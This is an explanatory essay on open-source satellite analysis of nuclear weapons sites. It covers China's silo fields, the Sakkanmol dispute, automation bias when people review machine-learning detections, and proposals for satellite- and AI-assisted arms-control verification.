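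The three groups that found the fields all relied on the resemblance to Jilantai, so their findings are not independent confirmations. If Kristensen had been wrong about what the domes there covered, the others would probably have repeated the mistake. US officials had their own satellites and secret sources. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear weapons, "all but confirmed" the finding on Twitter, according to the political scientists Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg in Good Authority. They think the command had probably known about the sites for a long time and may have kept quiet to protect its sources.

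A tweet without evidence is weak support by itself, particularly from a command that was warning Congress about China. Later official statements carry more weight because they include details that outside researchers had not supplied. In early 2024, press reports on US intelligence described silo lids that did not open properly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports new covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen that April and May. The covers were too low for loading missiles but would have suited repairs to the lids. The intelligence reports had come without pictures, but they offered an explanation for the work that the images alone could not have provided.

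### How many silos hold missiles?

Some of the silos may be empty, so researchers cannot work out how many missiles China has by counting them. In the late 1970s the United States planned to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. Lewis thought China was probably planning a similar "shell game", while Eveleth was neutral. Lewis's two extremes for Yumen were 1,200 warheads, if all 120 silos held missiles with ten warheads each, and 36, if there were 12 missiles with three each.

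In Arms Control Wonk's *A Second Silo Field* (2021), Lewis works out why empty silos could be worth building. He assumes that one American warhead has a 66% chance of destroying a silo and that the United States fires two at each. A silo then survives with a probability of

(1 − 0.66)² ≈ 0.12.

If the United States attacked 226 silos with two warheads each, about 26 silos would survive. If only 22 of the 226 contained missiles, two or three missiles would survive, with perhaps eight warheads, and Lewis thought that was enough to deter an attack. The United States would still have to use 452 warheads. Kristensen and Korda were less convinced that China was playing a shell game, hiding a few missiles among many silos, because one large field would have been enough for that and China was building several. Lewis thought the second field made a shell game more likely, since each extra silo would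 use up two more American warheads at little cost to China.

In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon wrote that China had loaded missiles into at least some of the silos. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the next edition, released in December 2025, raised the estimate to "likely" more than 100 across the three fields, or roughly a third of the silos. Liang adds that a Chinese government paper on arms control, published in November 2025, did not acknowledge the build-up.

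Outside researchers have not been able to confirm the figure. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote in January that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images, and suggested that the Pentagon might be relying on informants or intercepted communications. By July, Kristensen and colleagues had checked several types of images from different companies and still had not seen widespread loading. They add that it may have happened unobserved. Crews might finish loading a silo between one sharp image and the next, and a closed lid looks the same whether or not there is a missile below.

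The Pentagon's report also casts doubt on Lewis and Eveleth's conclusion that the silos were "likely" for the DF-41, because the missiles it describes in them belong to the older DF-31 family. At a parade in September 2025, China showed a canister marked DF-31BJ. Korda thinks the J stands for the Chinese word for "well," which the military also uses for silos.

The number of warheads is even more uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620, close to the Pentagon's figure in the low 600s, but the two estimates are not independent. The researchers could reach the Pentagon's total from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and their own estimate includes a significant number for missiles that China is still fielding. They believe that China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. In notes to the same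 estimate, Kristensen (2026) writes that about 34 might have been on missiles in January, with considerable uncertainty.

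## Checking findings before publication

Before publishing their finding of the Yumen silos, Lewis and Eveleth collected extra images to rule out a wind farm. Open-source researchers often check their work by looking for evidence against their own explanation and asking colleagues for their views. From 2016 to 2020, the James Martin Center also took a more organised approach by running Geo4Nonpro, a website where people outside the center could label what they recognised in satellite images of suspected weapons sites.

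### A selected crowd

In *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), the founders of the Geo4Nonpro site promised a "curated" crowd of experts a new campaign, or set of images, each month. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies invited 526 specialists and that 237 people joined. The center's *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020) lists experts, hobbyists and novices among the participants.

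On the 2018 version of the site, anyone who wanted to join emailed the center, and a staff member did some basic vetting. Members could then lay up to two images over a map, fade one into the other to compare dates, and drop pins with a short comment and a link. The center managed seven campaigns in the first 20 months.

Participation was low. One member, who claimed to be a high-school student, placed nearly 30 pins around a bombed research centre at Barzah in Syria, but images of a second Syrian site attracted one pin and a campaign on North Korean rocket motors "only a handful". Members were most active at places with large, recognisable objects, such as launch pads, and less active at ambiguous sites, where extra opinions would have helped more.

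The crowd noticed some useful things. At Shahrud, an Iranian missile-testing site, for example, a new member quickly spotted fresh scorching on the ground beside a possible test stand for rocket motors. But the staff had already seen one burn scar in the crater there and had cropped the new images to that crater, which gave the member a strong hint about where to look.

The most important find connected with the site was Kangson, a suspected uranium-enrichment plant in North Korea. A defector had described the plant, and the Washington Post had reported its existence. The center's researchers then worked out where it was, and an intelligence source confirmed the location to Ankit Panda, a reporter at The Diplomat. Members of the crowd helped describe the plant by labelling its entrance, main building and housing, but they did not discover it.

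Hanham and colleagues report that the first version had a cumbersome login, unpredictable outages and some minor security risks, so the center had a professional team rebuild it. During the Kangson campaign, which drew the most traffic, members could not add pins for a couple of days.

### Did the annotators agree?

Hanham and colleagues do not report how often members agreed. They considered the crowd too small for its annotations to train software to automate the analysis.

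The design would have made agreement hard to interpret anyway, because members saw everyone else's pins when they opened a campaign. Someone who has just read a pin labeled "security entrance" is not giving an independent opinion by agreeing with it. Members also could not reply to a pin they thought was wrong, although the center hoped to add that feature.

A proper test would give several people the same list of places and hide their answers from one another. Simple percentage agreement would still be misleading, because most places are not weapons sites and people can agree about those without much skill. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

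κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people examine 100 image chips and each reports six sites, but only two of their sites are the same. They agree on those two and on 90 empty chips, which is 92%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 89%. Kappa is therefore only 0.29, which is poor.

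Discussion can also improve labels. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), a study of labels for damaged buildings, a second person reviewed each label and a committee then discussed the results. The committee's final decisions differed from 37% of the original satellite labels and from 21% of those that the individual reviewers had already corrected. The Missouri team's labels for air-defence sites passed through two people in turn, but no committee discussed them. A committee can still be wrong, and its decision about a secret site remains an interpretation of an image.

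### The argument over Sakkanmol

People can agree on what a satellite image shows but disagree about what it proves. In November 2018, Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) described a North Korean missile base at Sakkanmol, in a mountain valley 85 kilometres north of the demilitarised zone. Their images, taken on 29 March that year, show barracks, greenhouses and seven tunnel entrances behind large banks of rock and earth.

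The identification relied on other evidence as well as the images. Bermudez had studied North Korea's missile forces since 1985 and had interviewed defectors and officials, some of whom used the name Sakkanmol in the early 1990s. The buildings resembled those at other missile bases, and vehicles that looked like launchers under camouflage had occasionally appeared outside the tunnels.

Other specialists largely accepted this. Catherine Dill of the James Martin Center called the discovery significant in Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base*, although she was not surprised that the base existed. There was also evidence from outside the images: South Korea's military had identified the base as the source of a March 2016 missile launch, according to a Korean newspaper cited in The Nation's *How ‘The New York Times’ Deceived the Public on North Korea*.

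The dispute was about how The New York Times presented the report. David Sanger and William Broad wrote that the images suggested "a great deception", because North Korea had offered to dismantle a launch site while continuing to improve more than a dozen others. Five months earlier, in Singapore, Kim Jong Un had promised President Trump that he would work towards denuclearisation.

Critics replied that North Korea had made no promise about these bases. Leon Sigal made this argument in 38 North's *The New York Times' Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018). The South Korean president's spokesman, quoted in Lee's *Secret missile sites?* (2018), made it too, and added that South Korean and American intelligence agencies already knew about the bases and were watching them with military satellites.

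This is a strong objection to the word "deception", but North Korea still had obligations, because the UN Security Council had ordered it in 2006 to suspend all activity related to its ballistic missile programme. Sanger and Broad could have argued more convincingly that North Korea was defying the Security Council, but that defiance was not news and did not depend on a new satellite image.

Sigal also pointed out that Bermudez, Cha and Collins had seen only minor changes at Sakkanmol since 2011. He was right about that base, but they had also mentioned "significant infrastructure developments" at several others. They did not say when that work took place, so it was weak evidence of what North Korea was doing in late 2018. The Nation objected to the dates of the published images, which were taken more than ten weeks before the Singapore summit and so could not show what happened after it.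 CSIS described the base as active in November 2018 but did not publish a newer image.

According to The Hill's *Trump*, the Times stood by its story, saying it was "based on satellite imagery analyzed by experts". The critics had mostly accepted the imagery and the experts' analysis, so this defense did not answer their criticism.

Bermudez, Cha and Collins had not accused North Korea of breaking an agreement. But they repeatedly called the base "undeclared", which may have suggested to readers that North Korea had a duty to declare it. Cha also defended the report by asking on Twitter how South Korea could excuse the North's "undisclosed" bases. CSIS later published a discussion between Sanger and Cha under the title *A Great Deception*.

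### Three different claims

The argument would have been clearer if everyone had separated what the images showed, what the site was, and whether North Korea had broken an obligation.

| Claim | Example from Sakkanmol | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible | Seven tunnel entrances behind banks of earth | Images from other dates, angles or companies |
| What the site is | An active base for short-range missiles | Documents, witnesses, recorded launches, comparison with known bases |
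| Whether a state broke an obligation | North Korea deceived the United States | The wording and date of a promise, and evidence of what the state did afterwards |

Better images help most in identifying what is at a site. They may do little to show what it was used for. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed the Barzah research centre in Syria, which they suspected was part of the country's chemical-weapons programme. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had concluded in November 2017 that there was no evidence of chemical weapons being developed, tested or produced there. Images taken after the strikes show demolished buildings and later a cleared site, but analysts cannot tell from them what people had been doing inside.

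A neural network's detection is only a starting point for claims about what is at a site, what it is for, and whether it violates an agreement. If a network had given Sakkanmol a high score, a person would still have had to check that the tunnel entrances were there, work out what they were for, and read whatever agreement North Korea was supposed to have broken.

### What analysts do before they publish

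The Federation of American Scientists' guide for new analysts divides the work into four steps: establishing context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. It uses the site of China's CFR-600 nuclear reactor as an example. At Sakkanmol, the context came from decades of interviews. An analyst who starts instead from a list of software detections may be tempted to look for context that fits the software's label.

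The best protection against this is a second, independent source. Different kinds of evidence can correct one another. In 1999, press reports described underground launch pads at Sakkanmol. Bermudez, Cha and Collins found no sign of them in commercial images and concluded that the reporters had probably misdescribed the tunnels. At Kangson, an anonymous official supported the center's identification. This support is useful, but readers cannot tell whether the official had separate evidence or found the center's images convincing.

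The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, can compare open sources with states' declarations and its own inspections. Jacques Baute, then the agency's head of information management, describes this in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018). In 2000 the agency held a workshop on Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which inspectors had uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Participants compared what inspectors had learned with what outsiders could have found in public sources before the war. They saw that open sources could have been valuable, but that it was hard to know which to believe. University researchers cannot send inspectors, so they may wait years for a comparable test of their conclusions.

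Analysts usually express confidence in words such as "possible" and "likely", and need to use them consistently. Hanham and colleagues call Kangson a "suspected" enrichment site in some places and simply an enrichment facility in others, including their summary. Confidence also falls quickly when a conclusion depends on several inferences. If an analyst is 90% sure that a tunnel holds launchers, 80% sure that the unit is active if it does, and 70% sure that an active unit has expanded since a given date, the chance that all three are true is

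0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%.

A headline about an expanding missile force would then be about as likely to be wrong as right, even though each step seemed reasonable.

Publishing coordinates and image dates lets other people check a finding. CSIS gave both for Sakkanmol, and warned that some of its information might prove incomplete or wrong. Researchers should correct mistakes just as openly. Lewis and Eveleth explained why they had changed their date for the start of construction at Yumen. In June 2024, CSIS changed a sentence in its key findings on Sakkanmol and added a dated note, but the note omits the old wording, so readers cannot see what changed.

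The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office released in 2020, includes humility, independence and transparency among its ethical principles. It covers human-rights investigations, where careless publication can endanger witnesses. Weapons research that uses defectors' accounts carries the same risk, because a detailed description of what someone saw near a secret plant could help a government identify that person.

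Analysts are not always free to share their evidence. Airbus gave the James Martin Center radar images of shelters in Kaliningrad that might hold Russian missiles, but the images had not cleared export controls when Hanham and colleagues published their report. Outsiders therefore could not check the center's interpretation of the images.

### Faked images

All these checks depend on the image being genuine. In 2016 analysts at the James Martin Center concluded that satellite images released by Russia's Defence Ministry after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine had been digitally altered. Image generators have since made it easier to produce an entire false scene, such as the artificial pictures of nuclear power plants that Glaser described in 2023.

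The simplest precaution is to get the image from the company that took it, rather than use a copy from a government briefing or social media. An analyst can then look for the same object in another company's images from around the same date. To pass that check, a forger would have to get matching false images into both companies' archives.

Shadows provide another test. On level ground,

shadow length = object height ÷ tan(sun's elevation).

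An analyst can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place, then check whether the shadows in an image fit its stated time and one another. A 20-metre chimney, for example, casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a 35-metre shadow at 30 degrees. A careful forger can get the shadows right, so a second image is better evidence.

An ordinary site detector doesn't protect against fakes, because it will give a convincing fake launch pad a high score. Checking where an image came from doesn't expose decoys either, because a genuine photograph can show a plywood launcher. Identifying the launcher as plywood requires other evidence.

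### Reviewing with software's help

People may also trust software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In an experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

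Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear-weapons and security research for the US government, have studied this problem with nuclear inspections in mind. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to find a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes on a cloudy background. Each person saw 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. One group worked without assistance. Others saw blue boxes that supposedly came from a machine-learning program, but the researchers had placed the boxes themselves to control the error rate.

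In the second of five experiments, 208 people worked with boxes that were correct in 50% to 95% of images. The errors were split equally among unmarked targets, boxes in images with no target, and boxes around the wrong shape when a target was present.

| Accuracy of the boxes | People's overall accuracy | Targets found when software left them unmarked | False alarms correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
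| No boxes | 80% | 74% of all targets | – |
| 70% | 91% | 66% | 94% |
| 80% | 93% | 67% | 97% |
| 90% | 96% | 52% | 89% |

People missed more targets when the software had missed them too. Without the software's boxes, they overlooked about 26% of targets, compared with 48% of the unmarked targets when the boxes were 90% accurate. The 48% is a rough figure because each person at that accuracy level saw only four images with unmarked targets. But *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, an earlier presentation by the same team (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021), also reports a significant drop in detection of unmarked targets at every level of software accuracy. The workers with boxes had better records than those without, so a difference in ability probably does not explain the drop.

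The boxes still helped overall. At 90% accuracy, they correctly marked 64 of the 72 targets. People accepted nearly all of those and found about two of the unmarked ones, for a total of about 65, compared with 53 for people working alone. That gain is worthwhile for most purposes, but less so in a search for secret sites, because real software is most likely to miss the unusual or well-hidden ones. Matzen and colleagues did not test this, because they spread the marking errors evenly to keep the comparison fair.

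False alarms were easier to catch because people only had to look inside the box. Even so, people whose boxes were 95% accurate rejected significantly fewer false alarms than those whose boxes were 50% accurate. Matzen and colleagues think the more accurate software made people complacent.

Warning people about the software did not reliably solve the problem. In the later experiments, which used less experienced workers, people told to watch for targets the software had missed found only 30% to 32% of them. People told that correctly identifying the images without a target was the most important part of the task searched the unmarked images more carefully and found 36% to 51% of the missed targets, compared with 20% to 30% for people given neutral instructions.

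### Does expertise help?

The Sandia team also tried a task closer to nuclear inspection, spotting the curved cooling towers of power stations in photographs that might instead show chimneys or windmills. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues compared how online workers and a small number of Sandia's nuclear specialists did with software that was right 80% of the time. Wrong suggestions made the online workers less accurate than they were with no help, but the specialists did no worse. A related report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, found that novices relied on the software more than experts did for the most difficult images.

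This is encouraging, but recognising a cooling tower is easy for a nuclear specialist. Radiologists did much worse on a task with more room for doubt. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, some with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. The share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Judging the purpose of an unfamiliar building in a satellite image seems more like reading a mammogram than spotting a cooling tower.

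Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue before seeing an AI's answer. After seeing it, they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake in 29. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong advice in an identification task less often than members of the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of automation bias in studies of experts working in their own field. It suggests that many online workers had little reason to check the software carefully.

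None of these experiments used satellite images of weapons sites. The Sandia researchers found different patterns in their two tasks, and *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing software in the setting where people will use it.

### Checking a list of candidates

The Sandia participants could still find an unmarked target because they saw the whole image. In the Missouri team's search of the Chinese coast, reviewers saw only the candidates, so they could not have found the site the software had dropped, however carefully they looked. This is a good reason to follow Gastelum and colleagues' advice and set detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

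The Missouri reviewers were also unlikely to become complacent in the way Matzen and colleagues describe, because more than 99% of their candidates were wrong, and boredom was a bigger danger. As detectors improve and most candidates are real, reviewers may start accepting them too readily. Asking reviewers to write down what they see before they learn the software's score could help, although the tumour experts made their own estimates first and were still sometimes misled.

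A research group could add images of known sites and known lookalikes to the list without telling the reviewers which they were. If the reviewers rejected 5 of 20 known sites, they might be missing roughly a quarter of the real sites on the list.

Finding out what the software missed is much harder. Suppose an analyst examines 10,000 randomly chosen chips that the software rejected and finds no sites. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of sites among rejected chips could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so a territory with 200,000 such chips could contain up to about 60 undiscovered sites. Testing the software on known sites left out of its training data takes less work, but it measures only how well the software finds sites like those people have already found.

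## Proposals to monitor nuclear forces by satellite and AI

Researchers outside government can rarely tell how many sites a search missed, because the countries they study do not give them a list of their sites. Arms-control treaties can require such lists. Under New START, Russia and the United States told each other where they kept their long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers, and each could send inspectors up to 18 times a year to check a sample. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

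In November 2025, Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda proposed a replacement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections without Inspectors*. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging lists. Cooperative technical means, such as uncovering weapons for satellites at agreed times, would take the place of inspectors.

Governments would do the monitoring, using their own satellites or commercial ones. Morić and Korda drew the idea from open-source research. They see an advantage in commercial images because a government could publish them as evidence of a violation without revealing the resolution of its secret satellites' images.

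### Declaring, uncovering and comparing

New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A missile launcher counted as deployed if it held a missile. Under the proposal, each country would again declare the number, type and location of its deployed weapons, and notify the other when it built, moved or scrapped one. Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a US–Soviet agreement in 1987, exist to carry such notices around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Sara Al-Sayed (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, discusses the centers as a possible model for messages about AI incidents.

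The monitoring country would then choose some of the declared objects and name a time window. The host would uncover them, a satellite would photograph them, and the monitoring country would compare the pictures with the declaration. If the two did not match, a joint commission would consider the discrepancy.

Part of this has a precedent in the earlier START I treaty, under which the United States cut up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for Soviet and later Russian satellites to photograph. New START required countries to display scrapped bombers for at least 60 days. Morić and Korda would extend the practice to weapons still in service, including re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

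| Object | What the host would do | What satellites could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo or submarine launch tube | Open the door or hatch | Whether it seems to hold a missile | Whether the object is a dummy |
| Front end of a missile | Take off the nose cover | How many re-entry vehicles it carries | Which of them are nuclear |
| Heavy bomber | Paint a code on its body or wings | Which aircraft is at which base | What weapons it carries |
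| Mobile launcher | Mark it and show it while it is at base | How many are at the base | How many are on patrol |
| Warhead store | Lay metal chains or packed sand across the access road | Whether a vehicle has crossed | What the vehicle carried |

### Opening five silos

Suppose a country declares 200 silos, 150 with missiles and 50 empty, but has secretly loaded 10 of the 50. The other country picks five of the supposedly empty silos at random, and the host opens their doors as a satellite passes. The chance that all five really are empty is

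(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31,

so there is a 69% chance of opening at least one silo that should not contain a missile. If the country makes a fresh random choice each year, the chance rises to about 97% after three years. With only two secret missiles, it would be 19% in the first year and 47% after three. A small sample can therefore deter a sizeable build-up, though a country might get away with one or two extra missiles for years.

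The calculation assumes that the host cannot remove a missile between learning which silos to open and opening them. Morić and Korda cite a 2000 estimate from Sandia National Laboratories that loading a Russian SS-18, a very large missile, took about 12 hours. If unloading takes about as long, six hours' notice would be short enough. The monitoring country would need a satellite overhead and a clear sky within those six hours.

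A monitoring system would also have to tell a loaded silo from an empty one, which may be the hardest part. Morić and Korda show a commercial satellite image of a submarine with its hatches open, taken with 30-centimetre pixels. Five bumps are visible in the tubes, but they could be missiles in their canisters or seals that keep out water. Government satellites can take sharper images. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch, from which outside analysts worked out that American satellites could take images with pixels of 10 centimetres or less.

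Morić and Korda think images that sharp could probably show whether a silo is loaded, if the weather is good and the host helps by lighting the inside, painting the missile a distinctive colour or putting a radar reflector in each empty silo. A dishonest host could hide a missile under a false floor. If a fifth of the loaded silos looked empty, the chance of detecting the 10 secret missiles in the first year would fall from 69% to 59%.

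Between these appointments, satellites would watch for crews loading silos. A crane and support vehicles are visible even in images with pixels of 2.5 to 4.5 metres. But a satellite that gets one usable image a day will miss half of all 12-hour operations, and a host that knows the satellite's orbit could time its loading to avoid every pass. Morić and Korda therefore want the interval between images to be shorter than the time it takes to load a silo, and they cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone achieved this.

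China's new silo fields give reason to doubt that satellite monitoring would be so easy in practice. If the Pentagon is right that more than 100 of those silos are loaded, crews loaded them at known sites while Korda and his colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial images. The researchers did not have continuous coverage and China had no duty to give notice, but an agreement could improve on both.

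### Counting warheads

An open silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries. New START's inspectors could check by asking the host to expose the missile's front section. A cover hid the details of the re-entry vehicles, but the inspectors could count the bumps the vehicles made in it.

Instead of counting warheads, countries could agree to treat every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number. Such a rule would make a limit easy to check but would not reveal the true number of warheads. New START treated each bomber as carrying one, whatever its actual load. If the rule assigned four warheads to a missile that could hold six, a country with 100 of these missiles would count as having 400 warheads, even if it had loaded 600.

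Morić and Korda's alternative is for the host to remove the nose cover and leave the re-entry vehicles in view while a satellite passes. This would need very sharp images, because a re-entry vehicle is only about half a metre wide at its base and would be less than two pixels across in the best ordinary commercial images. The count would also give only an upper limit on the number of warheads, because some of the visible cones may be decoys and satellite images cannot show which. Inspectors on the ground could use radiation detectors to check any object the host said was not nuclear.

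### What the software would do

Image-recognition software would play a supporting role in the proposed system, mostly at air bases. Radar satellites would photograph a base day and night, through any cloud, and an algorithm would find the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite there so that people could read the bombers' codes and compare them with the list. Morić and Korda illustrate the radar stage with 2020 images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base.

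Software would also monitor the roads around warhead storage sites. It would compare radar images from repeated satellite passes and alert a person if the ground had changed, for example because a lorry had crossed packed sand or dragged a metal chain out of place.

A base has few enough aircraft that a person can check the software's count. The software would still miss some details. American B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons have a small fin on each side that other B-52s lack, but the fin is about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in a good commercial image.

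When a government checks another country's declaration against the software's count, missed aircraft can make an honest country look deceptive or conceal cheating. If two countries each truthfully declare 60 bombers, but the software misses 5% of one country's aircraft and 20% of the other's, it will count 57 and 48, and the second country will seem to be hiding a dozen bombers. If the second country had 75 bombers and declared 60, the same 20% error would produce a count of 60, which would match the false declaration.

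### Training data for each country

A Union of Concerned Scientists profile, *Sara Al-Sayed*, describes Al-Sayed's work on how bias in training data could affect the way governments interpret images of each other's strategic weapons, and in turn the stability between them. The organisation advertised an online discussion for 26 October 2026, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring*. Neither the profile nor the announcement gives the number or origin of any images, a training method or an error rate, so they do not show how large the bias is in practice.

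A detector will probably lose some accuracy on sites that differ from those in its training images. American silos have doors that slide sideways, while Russian silos have hatches that swing upwards, so a network trained to recognise open American silos might miss Russian ones. China covered its silos with large domes during construction. A detector trained on bombers parked on dry concrete may also do badly on a snow-covered apron. SCSP reports that the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Newer networks are less sensitive to such variation, but only if their training images include it. The Missouri team got its best score by training on Chinese air-defence sites alone.

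Developers may therefore have to collect images country by country, which is hardest for countries with small forces because there is less to photograph. One network trained on all the images might do as well as a separate network for each country, but its developers should still measure its errors for each country. In the example of the two bomber fleets, an analyst who knew that the software missed a fifth of the second country's aircraft could have divided 48 by 0.8 to get the true figure of 60.

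Artificial images could fill some gaps. In a 2023 paper, Al-Sayed and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere described making them with game engines, the software used to build video games, for a practice verification exercise. A programmer can place a model of a launcher in snow, desert or forest and know exactly where it is. But the model includes only the details its maker knew about.

A cooperative agreement would supply training data, because every bomber with a painted code is a labelled example. However, the host would control those examples. It could display its declared bombers uncovered in rows and keep any undeclared ones under netting, and a network trained on the uncovered aircraft might not recognise the covered ones.

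The two governments would also have to decide whose software to use. If each trained its own, they might disagree about the same picture. If they shared one program, either could test it privately to learn which covers and paint schemes kept it from recognising a bomber. Keeping people in charge of the final count would reduce both problems, and is practical with a few dozen bombers at each base.

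### A trial beside a real inspection

In March 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a mock inspection at a military site in Menzingen, Switzerland, and Open Nuclear Network tried to support the inspectors with commercial satellite images. The organisers invented a treaty under which countries had to keep short-range nuclear warheads away from the bases that housed their missiles and aircraft. The inspectors had to confirm that one of these bases held no warheads.

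The satellites were meant to watch a base between the time inspectors named it and the time they arrived. Inspectors might need 2 to 12 hours to get there, and a cheating host could use that time to drive a warhead away. The rules therefore put the base into "lockdown" until the inspectors arrived. During lockdown, the host was not allowed to move any closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold a warhead in or out of the base.

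Shin, Bedenko and Podvig (2023), in *Use of Satellite Imagery in Support of On-Site Inspections*, report that Open Nuclear Network approached six companies, but only two could offer suitable times. Cloud then spoiled every high-resolution optical image ordered before the inspection and during the lockdown. The team had to check the host's site plan against an older Planet image with 3-metre pixels, which showed no significant differences in the buildings. A high-resolution image clear enough to count the vehicles on the site arrived the day after the inspection, too late to help.

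Radar worked better. ICEYE, a Finnish company, imaged the site at 14:12 and 20:56 during the lockdown. The team saw no significant differences between the two images, or between them and recent optical pictures. But when they processed the evening image to pick out moving objects, they saw signs of a possible vehicle on an exit ramp during the satellite's ten-second recording. Depending on the exact rules, this could have been a violation.

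The images could not show whether the vehicle was large enough to hold a warhead, what it carried or whether it left the site. Shin and colleagues do not report whether anyone on the ground confirmed that the vehicle existed. This would have been valuable to know, because the exercise was a rare chance to check a satellite detection against what people at the site knew.

Nor could the images show what happened in the 6 hours and 44 minutes between the two passes. If a lorry takes two minutes to drive out and a satellite records for ten seconds at a random moment in a 12-hour lockdown, the chance of recording the lorry in motion is

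(120 + 10) ÷ 43,200 ≈ 0.3%.

Comparing images from before and after can work better, since a lorry parked in the open in the first image will be missing from the second. Radar can also detect the tracks it leaves, but only if the satellite views the site from nearly the same angle on both passes. Open Nuclear Network had to use whatever passes were available, so the exercise did not test the method that Morić and Korda would rely on at warhead stores. It also did not test image-recognition software.

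Shin and colleagues conclude that satellite images alone, whether from governments or companies, cannot prove that a host obeyed a lockdown. They still think the images are useful, because a host that knows satellites are watching runs a risk if it cheats. More satellites would increase that risk. With only two radar passes in an afternoon and evening, a host that knew the schedule would have had hours to act unseen.

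### Second best to inspectors

Morić and Korda argue that Russia is unwilling to allow regular inspections, so the realistic alternative to a satellite agreement is no agreement. They do not present satellites as better than inspectors, but satellites would disturb bases less, which might allow more checks each year. Cooperating could also eventually make inspections acceptable again. The New START negotiators made a political choice when they settled on 18 inspections a year as enough for "effective verification".

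They cite an American government assessment from January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring can work. Nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". This is encouraging, but the finding covered only large-scale activity, and the department could draw on intercepted communications, informants and years of earlier inspections and data exchanges as well as satellites. The assessment is little evidence of how well a new agreement would work for a country such as China, which has never opened its nuclear forces to foreign inspectors.

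Morić and Korda are somewhat inconsistent about how much their method could achieve. They write in one passage that it could provide "the same degree of mutual transparency" as New START, but elsewhere they expect it to detect violations less reliably at first and to approach the reliability of the older methods over time. The more modest claim fits their evidence better, particularly for warheads, because better cameras could not replace a radiation detector.

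The proposal also depends on consent at every step, because a country can watch another's bases without permission but cannot make it open a silo. A refused appointment would be a warning sign, though the host might have an innocent reason, such as an exercise or a broken door. Morić and Korda suggest an informal agreement, which countries could join without ratifying a treaty. That would also make it easy to leave. Similarly, according to slides on Morić's work from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, satellites made it possible to verify the first US–Soviet arms agreements in the 1970s, but the two governments signed them because political conditions had changed.

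### Places missing from the list

Even a perfect check of every declared silo, bomber and store would not reveal a site that the host had left off its list. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that international inspectors concentrated on declared sites and largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. To look for undeclared sites, a government would still have to search large areas and accept some false alarms and missed sites.

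Morić and Korda reply that neither side appears to have hidden a warhead store under New START. They argue that a secret stockpile worth having would need guards, bunkers and several rows of fencing, which satellites can detect. They give examples of stores in Belarus and the United States that commercial images helped identify. These examples show that analysts can find some stores, but they don't establish what share analysts can find.

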